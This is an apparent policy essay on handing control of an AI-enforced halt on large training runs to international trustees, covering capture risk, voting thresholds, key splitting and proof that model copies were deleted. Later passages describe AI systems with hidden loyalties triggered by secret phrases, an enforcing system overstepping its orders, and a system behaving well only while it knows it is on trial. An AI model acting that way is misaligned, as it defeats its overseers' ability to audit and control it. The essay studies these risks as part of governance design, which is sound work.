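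The IAEA's inspectors knew far more about Iran's uranium before other states enforced the rules than they did afterwards. An AI-enforced halt would avoid this, because the system would stop a forbidden run without destroying anything, and the sensors would keep working. But it would also remove a safeguard, the time governments have to debate a finding before anyone acts on it. Governments argued for days over what the IAEA's findings meant, while the enforcing system would act within minutes. Someone who could alter the data, as World Bank staff did for China, could therefore shut down a rival's computing sites or hide an ally's training run.

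### The ozone panels

Technical bodies can include people with a stake in the result and still work well. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. They also set up expert panels to review what industry could do, and many of the experts worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. In their first assessment, in 1989, the panels nevertheless concluded that the world could cut CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996. Governments have now phased out about 99% of the substances that the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

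Several features kept the panels honest. The experts came from competing companies, including both makers and buyers of the chemicals, so somebody usually knew when a claim was false. The experts judged what was technically possible, and governments decided what to do. Some companies also expected to profit from selling substitutes. Scientists outside the panels could measure the chemicals in the air, and in 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC. Other scientists traced much of this pollution to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the Chinese government acted.

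The panels were less successful with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, except for critical uses, which the experts reviewed. American strawberry and tomato growers had strong political support and no equally cheap substitute, and the United States got exemptions for 2005 that came to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. It kept using exemptions for about a decade.

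AI development is more like methyl bromide than CFCs, because AI companies have nothing to sell in place of superintelligence and would gain most from exemptions. A recipient could still use similar panels for questions where companies' interests differ, such as how to monitor chips without exposing trade secrets. It should not ask people who would profit from new training runs whether those runs are safe.

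### How tightly members should control the body

Most of the tools that members use to keep staff from drifting would also help one member capture the body. Members who can dismiss a lazy director can also dismiss an independent one, and a budget that members renew each year lets the biggest contributor threaten to withhold its money every year. If governments gave up these tools, the staff could drift for a long time before anyone stopped them.

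Some ways of limiting drift add less risk of capture than others. Published reports and tests with planted breaches give every member the same information, so they leave the body less room to drift without giving a strong state much extra influence. Members can also choose the director carefully and for a single long term, so that nobody can offer a second term as a reward. Budget cuts are the worst tool, because they hurt the body only when a big contributor makes them. Members should generally monitor the body closely and make it hard to punish.

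If an international body's staff must stop every training run above 10^24 operations, there is little for a government to influence, but the rule gradually stops serving its purpose as training methods improve. If the staff may adjust the limit, they can keep up with the technology, but companies will want to influence them.

### Which functions are most exposed

In the running case, setting the limit is probably the function most exposed to capture, because it depends on technical definitions that few people follow. For example, chips can work with rough numbers or precise ones. If an expert committee decided that an operation on rough numbers counts as half an operation, a developer could train a model with 2 × 10^24 of them and stay within the limit. Loosening a definition should therefore count as lifting the halt, just as raising the limit does.

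Detection is the next most exposed function, because its data and its director can both come under pressure. Drift is also hardest to see here, because inspectors who report no violations may have missed some.

Vote-buying or pressure from a great power could sway the decision to lift the halt. Staff are less likely to drift into lifting it, since that takes a public vote. But members would depend on the staff's evidence when they voted, so staff who wanted the halt to end could influence the result through what they chose to study. Members should get a second assessment from people who don't work for the body.

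The staff have little to decide about enforcement as long as the system follows standing orders. The list of exempt sites and runs is the weak point, because one extra entry would exempt a whole project. Several independent parties should have to approve each new entry. Power beyond what enforcement requires would attract the most determined attempts at capture, which is one more reason for the holder to destroy that power before the handover.

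## One recipient or several

Each function attracts a different kind of pressure, so a holder might give the functions to different bodies or have several bodies share each one. Either choice would make it harder for one faction to take over the whole halt, but it would also slow decisions and leave gaps that nobody is responsible for.

### The case for one recipient

If a single body ran the halt, people would know whom to blame. If several bodies shared the work, the hospital in the running case might lose its servers because one wrote a bad definition, another misread the sensors and a third ordered the shutdown. Each could truthfully say that the others were also at fault.

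Shared control can also delay action in an emergency. During the war in Bosnia, both the UN and NATO had to approve air strikes, an arrangement called the dual key. In July 1995, Dutch peacekeepers in Srebrenica asked for air support several times as Bosnian Serb forces advanced. UN commanders refused or delayed most of the requests, and the planes that finally attacked on 11 July did little damage. The town fell that day, and Serb forces then killed about 8,000 men and boys. The dual key was only one cause of the delay, since UN officials also feared for peacekeepers whom the Serbs were holding. But the UN soon transferred its power to approve strikes from a civilian envoy to a general, and NATO began a sustained bombing campaign at the end of August.

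Bodies that divide the work may also fail to share what they know. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one suspected member of al-Qaeda had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI, which was responsible for finding such people inside the country, began looking for them only in late August 2001. Both men were among the hijackers on 11 September. If one body tracked chips during a halt and another watched training runs, the first might record 500 missing chips and the second an unusually quiet data centre, and nobody might connect the two.

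An AI-enforced halt weakens the argument about speed, because only dangers that the standing orders don't cover would still need a quick decision. Scher and colleagues keep their council small partly so that it can change the treaty quickly in such cases. But a council that can tighten the limit quickly can also loosen it just as fast, unless the rules treat the two changes differently.

### Veto players and mutual restraint

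In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Change becomes harder for a government as the number of veto players grows, but only if their preferences differ.

For example, suppose that three governments must agree on any new limit on training runs, and that each prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal, measured in powers of ten. The present limit is 10^24 operations, and their ideals are 10^24.5, 10^25 and 10^26. The most cautious government will accept nothing above 10^25, because that is as far above its ideal as the present limit is below it. The others would go higher, but they need its consent. Adding a fourth government with an ideal of 10^25.5 would not change the highest possible limit, because it would accept everything the most cautious one accepts. If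 the fourth government's ideal were 10^24.1 instead, the highest possible limit would fall to 10^24.2, about 1.6 times the present one.

A holder who wants several trustees to protect the halt should choose ones who have real disagreements with one another, because five close allies would offer little more protection than one. At least one trustee should be much more cautious than the rest.

Veto players protect the status quo, even when it is a limit that better training methods have made too high. Tsebelis also argues that officials and judges gain freedom when the veto players can't agree to overrule them. Dividing authority over the halt would therefore give the technical staff more room to depart from their mandate. Automatic cuts would help keep the limit from becoming too high, and fixed terms for senior staff would help keep the staff to their mandate.

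Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, makes a broader argument for dividing power in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that people need protection both from anarchy, where nobody restrains anyone, and from hierarchy, where one ruler restrains everyone else. He calls the alternative negarchy, where the parties restrain one another. His main example is the United States before the Civil War, where the states had a common government but kept their own militias, so neither level could easily dominate the other. He also thinks the area needing common restraint grows as weapons let people destroy one another from further away, and that nuclear weapons have extended it to the whole world. Superintelligence would do the same if Yudkowsky is right about the danger.

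The American example also shows the risk, since the arrangement ended in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. The states had enough armed power to restrain the federal government, and eleven of them used it to try to leave. A trustee that can only refuse to approve a training run is much less dangerous than one with an army. Deudney's argument therefore works best for a halt if the trustees restrain one another with vetoes.

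### Sharing one power or separating several

A holder can divide one power among several trustees so that none can use it alone, for example by requiring five governments to vote on lifting the halt. Or it can give different functions to different bodies, so that one sets the limit, another detects breaches and a third decides whether to lift the halt.

Sharing a power protects against the capture of one trustee, but separating functions may not. Suppose four bodies each have one function and an independent 2% chance of capture per year, and any captured body could end the halt in practice by itself. For example, a captured detection body could hide a forbidden run, and a captured standard-setter could redefine what counts as an operation. The chance that a faction captures at least one of the four is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8% a year. A single body with all four functions would have a 2%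 chance, so separation would nearly quadruple the risk.

Separation has other advantages. A faction that captured the detection body could hide a training run but couldn't use the enforcing system against a rival. Separate bodies can hire the right people for each job, and they can check one another. For example, the enforcing body could refuse to recognise a new definition until the detection body had reported how many existing training runs the definition would permit. If two captured bodies had to cooperate to break the halt, the yearly risk would fall to about 0.2%.

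A holder can both give each function to a different body and require several trustees to approve each body's most dangerous decisions. More approvals would cause more delay, so they should be required only for decisions that could end the halt, and staff should make the routine ones.

### The mathematics of five trustees

A k-of-n rule lets a group of n trustees act only if at least k of them agree. Suppose five trustees decide whether to lift the halt, each makes mistakes independently, and lifting would in fact be dangerous. If each has a probability p of wrongly agreeing, the probability that at least k do so is

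P = Σ C(5, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(5 − j), adding the terms from j = k to 5.

C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j trustees out of five. If p is 0.1 and three must agree, this gives 10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 for exactly three, 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 for exactly four, and 0.1^5 for all five. The total is about 0.0086.

The trustees could also make the opposite mistake and keep the halt when lifting it would be safe. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three refusals are enough to block the change. If each trustee independently has a 0.2 probability of wrongly refusing, the probability of at least three refusals is 10 × 0.2^3 × 0.8^2 + 5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8 + 0.2^5, or about 0.058.

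| Votes needed to lift the halt | Chance of a wrongful lift | Chance of a wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.0003 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.081 | 0.0067 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.058 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.26 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.67 |

Requiring four of five votes instead of three lowers the chance of a wrongful lift by about 0.008 and raises the chance of a wrongful block by about 0.2. If lifting is as likely to be safe as dangerous, the stricter rule is better when a wrongful lift is at least 25 times as bad as a wrongful block. Requiring all five votes instead of four is worthwhile only if a wrongful lift is about 900 times as bad. Someone who thinks a wrongful lift would probably kill everyone might accept unanimity, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated would prefer three or four votes.

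The table covers only one vote. If the trustees voted every year for thirty years while lifting remained dangerous, the chance of at least one wrongful lift would be about 23% under the 3-of-5 rule and 1.4% under the 4-of-5 rule. Voting every three years would reduce the 3-of-5 figure to about 8%. Another reason for the stricter rule is that trustees who wrongly block a change can correct that at the next vote, but they may never get the chance to correct a wrongful lift.

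These numbers hold only if the trustees make mistakes independently. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one faction captures all five. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the chance of a wrongful lift becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 0.028, more than three times as high. Under unanimity, it rises from one in 100,000 to about one in fifty. Requiring more votes does almost nothing to reduce this risk, so the holder would do better to choose trustees whom no single faction could easily capture.

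Trustees can all make the same mistake even if no one bribes or threatens them. In the running case, all five governments would probably rely on the enforcing system's records, so errors in those records could mislead all of them, even though they distrust one another. Each trustee should therefore have its own inspectors and at least some sensors that don't report through the enforcing system.

If a faction controls two of the five trustees, a 3-of-5 rule fails if any of the other three makes a mistake, which has a probability of about 27%. A 4-of-5 rule fails only if at least two of them do, which has a probability of 2.8%.

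### Why stopping should be easier than lifting

A halt should need few votes to start and many to lift, because failing to stop a dangerous project could be irreversible, while stopping a harmless one for a few weeks usually isn't. People sometimes want the same majority to start and end an emergency measure because this seems fair to both sides, but it would be a poor rule for a halt.

The trustees might need to stop something that the existing halt permits, such as a new training method that works below 10^24 operations. If each trustee votes to stop a harmless project with probability 0.1 and fails to vote to stop a dangerous one with probability 0.2, the table applies again. If one vote were enough, the trustees would almost never miss a danger, but they would stop 41% of harmless projects. If two votes were needed, they would miss about 0.7% of dangers and stop about 8% of harmless projects.

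A reasonable rule might let any two trustees order a thirty-day stop, which would lapse unless a third agreed to continue it. The ordinary limit would still apply after a lapse. The stop should cover training but leave existing models running, so that two governments couldn't shut down models used by a rival's hospitals during a trade dispute.

The number of votes needed to stop a project plus the number needed to permit it again should exceed the number of trustees. If two of the five trustees could order a stop and the other three could cancel it, the two groups could reverse each other's decisions indefinitely. If cancelling a stop takes four votes, the two who ordered it can keep it in force until it lapses or one of them changes their mind.

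### Multi-Sovereign MAIM

Some proposals for governing AI without a holder would give many states the power to stop dangerous development. They build on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence, so they will stop the rival with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres and power supply. Each country would then have a reason to hold back, as nuclear powers do.

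Multi-Sovereign MAIM would add a central organisation and more enforcers. Most advanced computing would move to a few remote sites under the organisation's control. The organisation could punish a member by cutting off its access to the best AI models, then to all advanced models, and in the worst cases to computing. The members would also have remote off-switches for the sites, and about 30% of members acting together could use them even if the organisation objected. As a last resort, any state with suitable weapons could attack a site without a vote. This is meant to protect the world if somebody captures the organisation.

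The collective off-switch is a k-of-n rule with a low threshold, which suits a power to stop things. If all 193 UN members joined and had one vote each, any 58 of them could stop a project. The 58 least populous members, with less than 1% of the world's people between them, could therefore demand money or favours in return for leaving a site alone. This threat would be weaker if each stop lapsed after thirty days.

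If any one state can attack alone, the rule is 1-of-n, which is much more dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that nine states could attack and each had a 1% chance each year of doing so by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 8.6% a year and 60% over ten years. Building the data centres far from cities would save lives, but a government whose main computing site had just been destroyed might still retaliate.

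Supporters reply that a state would attack only after warnings, trade restrictions and cyberattacks had failed, so its opponent would have several chances to back down. They also cite Ukraine's strikes inside Russia, which have not provoked a nuclear response. That comparison is weak, because Ukraine was already at war and has no nuclear weapons, whereas many of the states in this plan would be nuclear powers at peace. There would also not always be time for warnings, since the twenty hidden sites in the running case could finish a forbidden training run in about two days.

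*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises another difficulty. Deterrence works only if the people running an AI project already believe that continuing carries a serious risk of sabotage or war, and some of them may not know about that risk. The paper accepts that a race to AGI would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and leaves open which risk is greater. Multi-Sovereign MAIM could make misunderstandings more likely, because it asks states to announce deliberately vague thresholds for intervention. Vague thresholds spare a government from having to attack just to keep its word, but make it easier for a rival to misjudge how far it can go.

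Supporters of deterrence think states can manage these dangers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of MAIM that capable states would be likely to threaten sabotage anyway and that the right measures could stabilise the situation. Barnett and Scher suggest that such measures would have to ensure each side can see what the others are doing and sabotage it, and governments can deliberately increase both abilities. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that this assumes observers can recognise dangerous progress while stopping it would still prevent superintelligence.

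After an AI-enforced halt, much of this would already exist. The sensors would show every government what the others' large sites were doing, the threshold would be an exact number, and everyone would have seen the system stop forbidden runs. States could keep Multi-Sovereign MAIM's off-switches and give up its attacks.

They would still need a way to deal with a captured organisation. Plan A, the US–China scheme for slowing AI development, offers one. Each country's chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other. Five trustees could use the same method if engineers found a way to split the keys among them. The sites would run as long as four of the five approved, so any two could stop a captured organisation by withholding approval.

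Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines whether governments would use such powers. Plan A also places American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each government can destroy the other's if the other cheats. Forethought argues that detecting a violation might take days, which could be too long if the world had so much computing power that AI could reach superintelligence in a week. It also argues that with more than two parties, a government would have to trust its rivals to act. If Europe caught up, for example, some of its data centres might be within reach of China but not the United States, and the Americans would depend on China to destroy them.

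Forethought worries most that governments would choose not to act. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but under Plan A it would also deter enforcement, because a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. Presidents change, companies would lobby against the destruction, and a few days of hesitation might be fatal. Forethought suggests that, as computing power grows, reliable AI systems might have to bomb data centres without human approval.

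An AI-enforced halt avoids most of these problems, because nobody has to decide whether to destroy much of the economy to stop one training run. But a government that seized a site on its territory and replaced the chips' controls could make the off-switches useless. Other states would then have to choose between sanctions, force and letting it continue. Trustees can make this less likely by controlling the supply of new chips, but they can't rule it out.

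### Who could certify that lifting is safe

The most widely signed statement on a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is both broad scientific consensus that people will develop it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released the statement in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that its supporters ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

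The statement doesn't say who would decide whether its conditions had been met. The conditions concern very different things, so it makes sense for different groups to judge them. Scientists can judge whether an alignment method is safe, which few voters can do, but it is voters who have the right to decide how much risk everyone should accept, and scientists have no special right to decide that for them.

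The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI is the most obvious existing body to certify a scientific consensus, though the General Assembly would first have to widen its mandate. National academies of science could instead nominate a new panel. Either panel should assess a particular design and training plan, because a general consensus that superintelligence can be safe is little evidence that a given project will be.

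"Broad" also needs a definition. A panel of 40 might require 36 votes and ask dissenters to publish their reasons. The result would still depend on who joined the panel. After a long halt, most of the experts might be alignment researchers judging methods they had spent their careers on, and some would hope to see those methods used. People who expected the problem to be unsolvable might have left the field, so a panel chosen only from the remaining specialists could reach a consensus partly because the doubters were gone.

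A second panel could look for flaws in the first panel's case. If each panel wrongly certified an unsafe design with probability 0.1, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so with probability 0.01. But if half of each panel's errors came from evidence that misled both, the probability would be about 0.05. The second panel should therefore run its own experiments. Most of these would have to stay within the existing limit, so some important evidence might be impossible to get without research the halt forbids.

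No existing body is well placed to certify public support. The General Assembly represents governments, and many of them don't allow their citizens to vote freely. A petition with 71,390 signatures is no better, since that is fewer than one for every 100,000 people in the world. Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' poll found 64% agreement with the statement, which calls for a ban, and 5% support for the status quo. But people who support a ban might disagree about when to end it. Polling a random sample could also record what people think on a given day, before they have had a chance to hear the arguments.

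A worldwide referendum would give the clearest answer, though a simple majority could hide strong opposition in many countries. To address a similar problem, Australia requires constitutional changes to win a national majority and majorities in at least four of its six states. Voters have approved only 8 of 45 proposals, and five others won a national majority but too few states. A similar rule for lifting the halt might require 60% of all votes and majorities in two-thirds of countries. A specially elected global assembly could organise the vote and certify the result. In countries without free elections, independent organisations could privately survey a random sample of people, but some governments would refuse.

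Requiring public approval as well as scientific certification would make lifting the halt more legitimate but not much safer. Most voters would rely on what the scientists told them, so a panel that wrongly certified a design could persuade the public too. The scientists should therefore report before the public votes, and a favourable vote should never override a negative finding.

It is also unclear which projects the conditions should cover. The statement would ban superintelligence, while the halt in the running case bans every training run above 10^24 operations. A run of 10^25 might produce a useful medical model nowhere near superintelligence, and a worldwide referendum on each such model would be absurd. But somebody would have to judge which projects were close enough to superintelligence to need a referendum. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, doubts that the law can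 easily define, in computational terms, when a machine resembles a human mind, and superintelligence is no easier to define. One solution is to let the scientific panel approve small increases up to a fixed ceiling and require both certificates for anything above it. Neither the panel nor the staff who enforce the limit should be able to move the ceiling.

The enforcing system's custodian could change the limit only after receiving both certificates, and the treaty should say whether it must then do so or may still refuse. A right to refuse would give one more party a veto, which would make a wrongful lift less likely but would also let a government that profits from the halt keep it going. If new evidence later overturned the consensus, the scientific panel should be able to suspend development by itself for a short period while the trustees decide whether to restore the full halt.

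## Transferring, sharing or dismantling the enforcing system

A rule that lets the custodian change the limit only after receiving both certificates does little if someone else still controls the enforcing system. A holder that steps down therefore has to decide what to do with the system, which it could transfer to the recipient, place under the shared control of several trustees, or dismantle.

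The enforcing system has five parts, and transferring, sharing or dismantling it would do something different to each of them. The weights make up the trained AI model, computers run it, and sensors at the computing sites feed it data. Access keys are secret numbers that prove an order comes from someone entitled to give it. The staff know how to repair the system and what its alarms usually mean.

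| Part | Transfer | Sharing | Dismantling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Recipient gets them, holder deletes its copies | Trustees each keep a piece of an encrypted copy | Everyone deletes all copies |
| Computers | Recipient runs them | Trustees guard them jointly, in several countries | Owners wipe them and put them to other uses |
| Sensors | Report to the recipient | Report to every trustee | Owners remove them, or human inspectors take them over |
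| Access keys | Recipient makes new ones | Several trustees must act together | Nobody has a valid key |
| Staff knowledge | Staff change employer or train successors | Each trustee trains its own experts | Staff still have it |

A holder can combine the options, for example by sharing the keys and dismantling the AI model but leaving the sensors in place. The holder's staff would keep their knowledge even if the whole system were dismantled.

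### Changing whom the system obeys

Keys are the easiest part to transfer. In the running case, suppose the sensors and off-switches accept only orders digitally signed with a private key that only the holder knows. Each device checks the signature with a matching public key. To transfer control, the recipient should make a new private key, and engineers should replace the public key in every device so that the old private key no longer works. If the holder gave the recipient its existing private key instead, it could keep a copy, and nobody could tell.

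The weights are much harder to transfer, because training determines whose orders an AI model follows and what it does without orders, and new keys don't change that. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. One of the main risks it describes is that a system's builders might give it a secret loyalty to themselves. A holder with such a system could step down in public, let the recipient take the blame for unpopular decisions, and still have the final say. The holder's leaders might not know, since a few engineers could add the loyalty without telling them.

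Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, but testing a system's behavior is a weak way to find them. Its builders could train it to behave perfectly until it receives a secret phrase. If the phrase is ten words long and each word comes from a list of 10,000, there are 10^40 possibilities. Auditors who tried a billion a second would need more than 10^23 years to try them all.

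Experiments at the AI company Anthropic show that such behaviour can be hard to remove, but that auditors can sometimes find it. In 2024 its researchers trained models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour from the largest models. In 2025 other researchers there gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. A determined conspirator would probably hide an aim better, since this one was fairly crude and the researchers wanted to learn whether people could find it. Still, the result suggests that, well before any handover, the recipient needs the weights, the training data and the records of how the holder built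 the system.

The recipient could avoid the audit by training a replacement, with observers from rival governments checking the data. But a system that could police the world's computing would almost certainly take far more than 10^24 operations to train, so the recipient would first need the largest exemption from the halt that anyone had requested. If the recipient used the old system to help train the new one, a hidden loyalty might also carry over.

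Even a system with no hidden loyalty may exceed its orders. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The holder in the running case presumably solved this problem, since its halt lasted two years without a disaster. But those two years show only how the system behaves under the people who trained it. The recipient should run the system for some months on copies of real sensor data, with its switches disconnected, and compare its decisions with those of human inspectors. This would catch mistakes and overreach, though a system that recognised the trial could behave well until it ended.

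### Splitting a key among trustees

The simplest way to share the system is to prevent any trustee from giving it a new order alone. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979, when Adi Shamir and George Blakley each published a method of secret sharing, dividing a secret number into pieces so that only a large enough group of pieces reveals it.

Shamir's method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5. The holder draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 5 + 3x, and gives each trustee one point on it: (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two trustees can combine their points to draw the line and find the 5. One trustee alone can draw many lines through a single point, so the secret could be any number. If four trustees must agree, the holder uses a curve that takes four points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with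 a limited set of whole numbers, which ensures that too few pieces reveal nothing.

Trustees can also replace their pieces without changing the secret. If the line becomes y = 5 + 7x, the new points are (1, 12), (2, 19) and (3, 26). Somebody who stole the old point (1, 8) and the new point (2, 19) would get a line that crosses the y-axis at −3 instead of 5. If a coup put one trustee's piece in dangerous hands, the others could protect the secret by issuing new pieces among themselves and deleting their old ones.

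With secret sharing, trustees must combine their pieces to use the secret, and whoever owns the computer they use can copy the whole secret and later act alone. Trustees can avoid this with a joint signature. Each trustee uses its own piece to make part of the signature, so the complete key never exists in one place. Sensors and switches would then act on a changed order only if enough trustees had signed it. Under a 4-of-5 rule, which makes wrongful lifting far less likely than a bare majority does, bribing one trustee would achieve nothing.

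A similar arrangement already protects the internet's naming system. ICANN, which took over that system from the American government, has a master key that lets computers check that the root zone file is genuine. The key is kept in special hardware at two American sites. At each site, at least three of seven appointed volunteers from different countries must normally bring their smartcards before anyone can use it. These key ceremonies take place about four times a year, and anyone can watch them online. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone one for a few days while a locksmith drilled into a safe that wouldn't open. A delay like that would matter little for a halt under standing orders, but permanently losing two pieces under a 4-of-5 rule would leave nobody able to change the orders. Trustees therefore need sealed spare pieces, although these increase the risk of theft.

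Model weights are harder to split among countries than keys are. Splitting encrypted weights among several countries, as Forethought suggests for its proposed AGI project, protects a stored copy. But a model can't run while its weights are encrypted and split, except with methods that are still far too slow. Some computer has to hold the whole model in memory, and the people guarding that computer might be able to copy it. Sharing the weights therefore depends on tamper-resistant chips and on guards from several countries watching the computer together.

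Shared approval also covers only the orders that people give. If the enforcing system decided on its own to go further than its standing orders, the trustees would have no order to approve or refuse. Each trustee should therefore be able to switch off the AI model, at least briefly, while simpler programs continue to stop runs above the limit. This is safer than letting each trustee suspend the halt.

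### Proving that no copy survives

If the enforcing system is dismantled, nobody can capture it and the holder can't secretly control it. But the holder must prove that it has destroyed every copy, which is difficult. Suppose the model has 2 trillion weights of one byte each (an invented figure). The file would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, 25 chips could run one copy, and the sensors in the running case ignore sites with fewer than 1,000 chips.

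A secret copy of the enforcing system would be more valuable once the other copies were gone, because its owner would have the only such system in the world. It couldn't command the sensors if their keys had been changed, but the enforcing system got into the electricity grids without being given keys, and a copy could try to do the same.

The holder can offer partial evidence that no secret copy of the weights exists. If it had kept the weights at one site from the beginning and limited the site's outgoing connection to one megabyte a second, a thief would have needed about 23 days of uninterrupted copying to remove them. Independent records showing no such transfer would make a secret copy unlikely. Staff could also testify, and whistleblower rewards might persuade anyone who knew of a copy to report it. But the holder has to install the limit and invite observers before it starts using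 the system, when it probably has other priorities.

### How inspectors checked South Africa's bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six and part of a seventh in the 1970s and 1980s. Stumpf, who worked for the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, records that the government dismantled them fully before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. The government kept the programme secret until 24 March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk revealed it to Parliament and invited the IAEA to examine what remained.

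By then the bombs no longer existed, and officials had destroyed about 12,000 documents, according to South African History Online. Kelley, the only weapons engineer on the IAEA's team, describes the inspections in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). South Africa let the inspectors go wherever they asked, but a prior agreement excluded two subjects, its foreign suppliers and its missiles and aircraft. Checking the weapons took about 30 working days in the field, while checking the uranium took hundreds.

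The checks were possible because uranium can't be copied. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind used in bombs. If the waste from an enrichment plant still contains 4 kilograms, inspectors can ask to see the other 3. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos explain that the inspectors worked through old accounts and measured the remaining material. In 1992, before de Klerk's announcement, the IAEA had reported apparent discrepancies at two enrichment plants. Once the inspectors counted the uranium used in the weapons, the output of the older plant matched South Africa's declaration, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The IAEA confirmed the dismantlement in August 1994, but it didn't declare all of the country's nuclear material accounted for and in peaceful use until 2010.

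South Africa also claimed to have destroyed its nuclear weapon drawings and software, according to an archived note on the inspections, *South Africa* (2023). No measurement could confirm this. The IAEA could accept the claim because a design is useless without uranium, and it was monitoring the uranium. An AI model's weights are both the software and the dangerous material. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the computing hardware, so a recipient that wanted a check like the IAEA's would have to account for chips in groups much smaller than 1,000.

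Kelley's first lesson is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. The holder should therefore let inspectors copy its records of how it trained the model, where it stored the weights and who had access before it deletes the weights. The inspectors must also keep those records safe. In the late 1990s the IAEA lost its files on the daily work in South Africa, and when some turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them.

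South Africa's nuclear disarmament succeeded partly because the government wanted people to believe it had disarmed. The country also ended its chemical and biological weapons programmes, but outsiders verified only the end of the nuclear one, according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*. AI model weights are more like a germ culture than a nuclear weapon, because anyone who has a copy of the weights can make more.

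### The last stocks of smallpox

Governments have failed for four decades to destroy the last stocks of the smallpox virus. The WHO declared in 1980 that vaccination had eradicated the disease. The last person to die of it, Janet Parker, caught it in 1978 in a Birmingham medical school building that housed a smallpox laboratory. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples or sent them away, and by 1984 only two places, in Atlanta and Moscow, officially had any. The Russian stock later moved to a laboratory in Siberia.

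WHO's member states agreed to destroy these stocks too, and set June 1999 as the date. They postponed the destruction, first to 2002 and then indefinitely, so that scientists could keep working on vaccines and drugs. Critics reply that every year of storage risks another accident like the one in Birmingham. Both stocks still exist, and WHO experts inspect the laboratories regularly.

The smallpox case supports sharing in one respect, because two rival governments have kept the virus under outside inspection for forty years and it hasn't escaped from either official store. But much went undetected. Ken Alibek, a former manager of the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that the Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon by the tonne while it was an official custodian. In 2014 American officials found forgotten vials in a government storeroom in Maryland, and at least two contained live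 virus. Nobody had lied about them, so even an honest holder of the enforcing system could miss a copy.

Scientists can now remake a virus even if nobody has kept a sample. In 2017, a Canadian team announced that it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered for about $100,000. An enforcing system would be much harder to rebuild while the halt prevents large training runs, but the engineers who built the first one would know how. The recipient therefore has a reason to employ them, even if it dismantles everything they made.

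### The dispute over order in 1946

After the Second World War, the United States offered to give its monopoly on atomic weapons to an international body, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on who should go first. This is the closest precedent for a handover after an AI-enforced halt.

In January 1946 the American secretary of state appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its consultants were led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority, and included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They didn't think inspections alone would work, because making fuel for a power station and making it for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant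 itself. A government that mined uranium on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries so that none could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the ones on its territory.

The consultants had not planned to set out stages for giving up the American atomic monopoly, because they worried that doing so would look like distrust of the Soviet Union. Members of Acheson's committee insisted on including them. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime science, argued that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger.

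The final text of March 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive), therefore includes a section on the transition. The Authority would first take control of uranium supplies. Governments would negotiate the timing of the rest, including American plants and bombs. The United States would disclose its knowledge as each stage required, starting with theory and possibly leaving weapons research until late. The consultants assured American readers that the plants would stay in the United States during the transition. If the plan broke down, they wrote, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", a conclusion Soviet readers could also draw.

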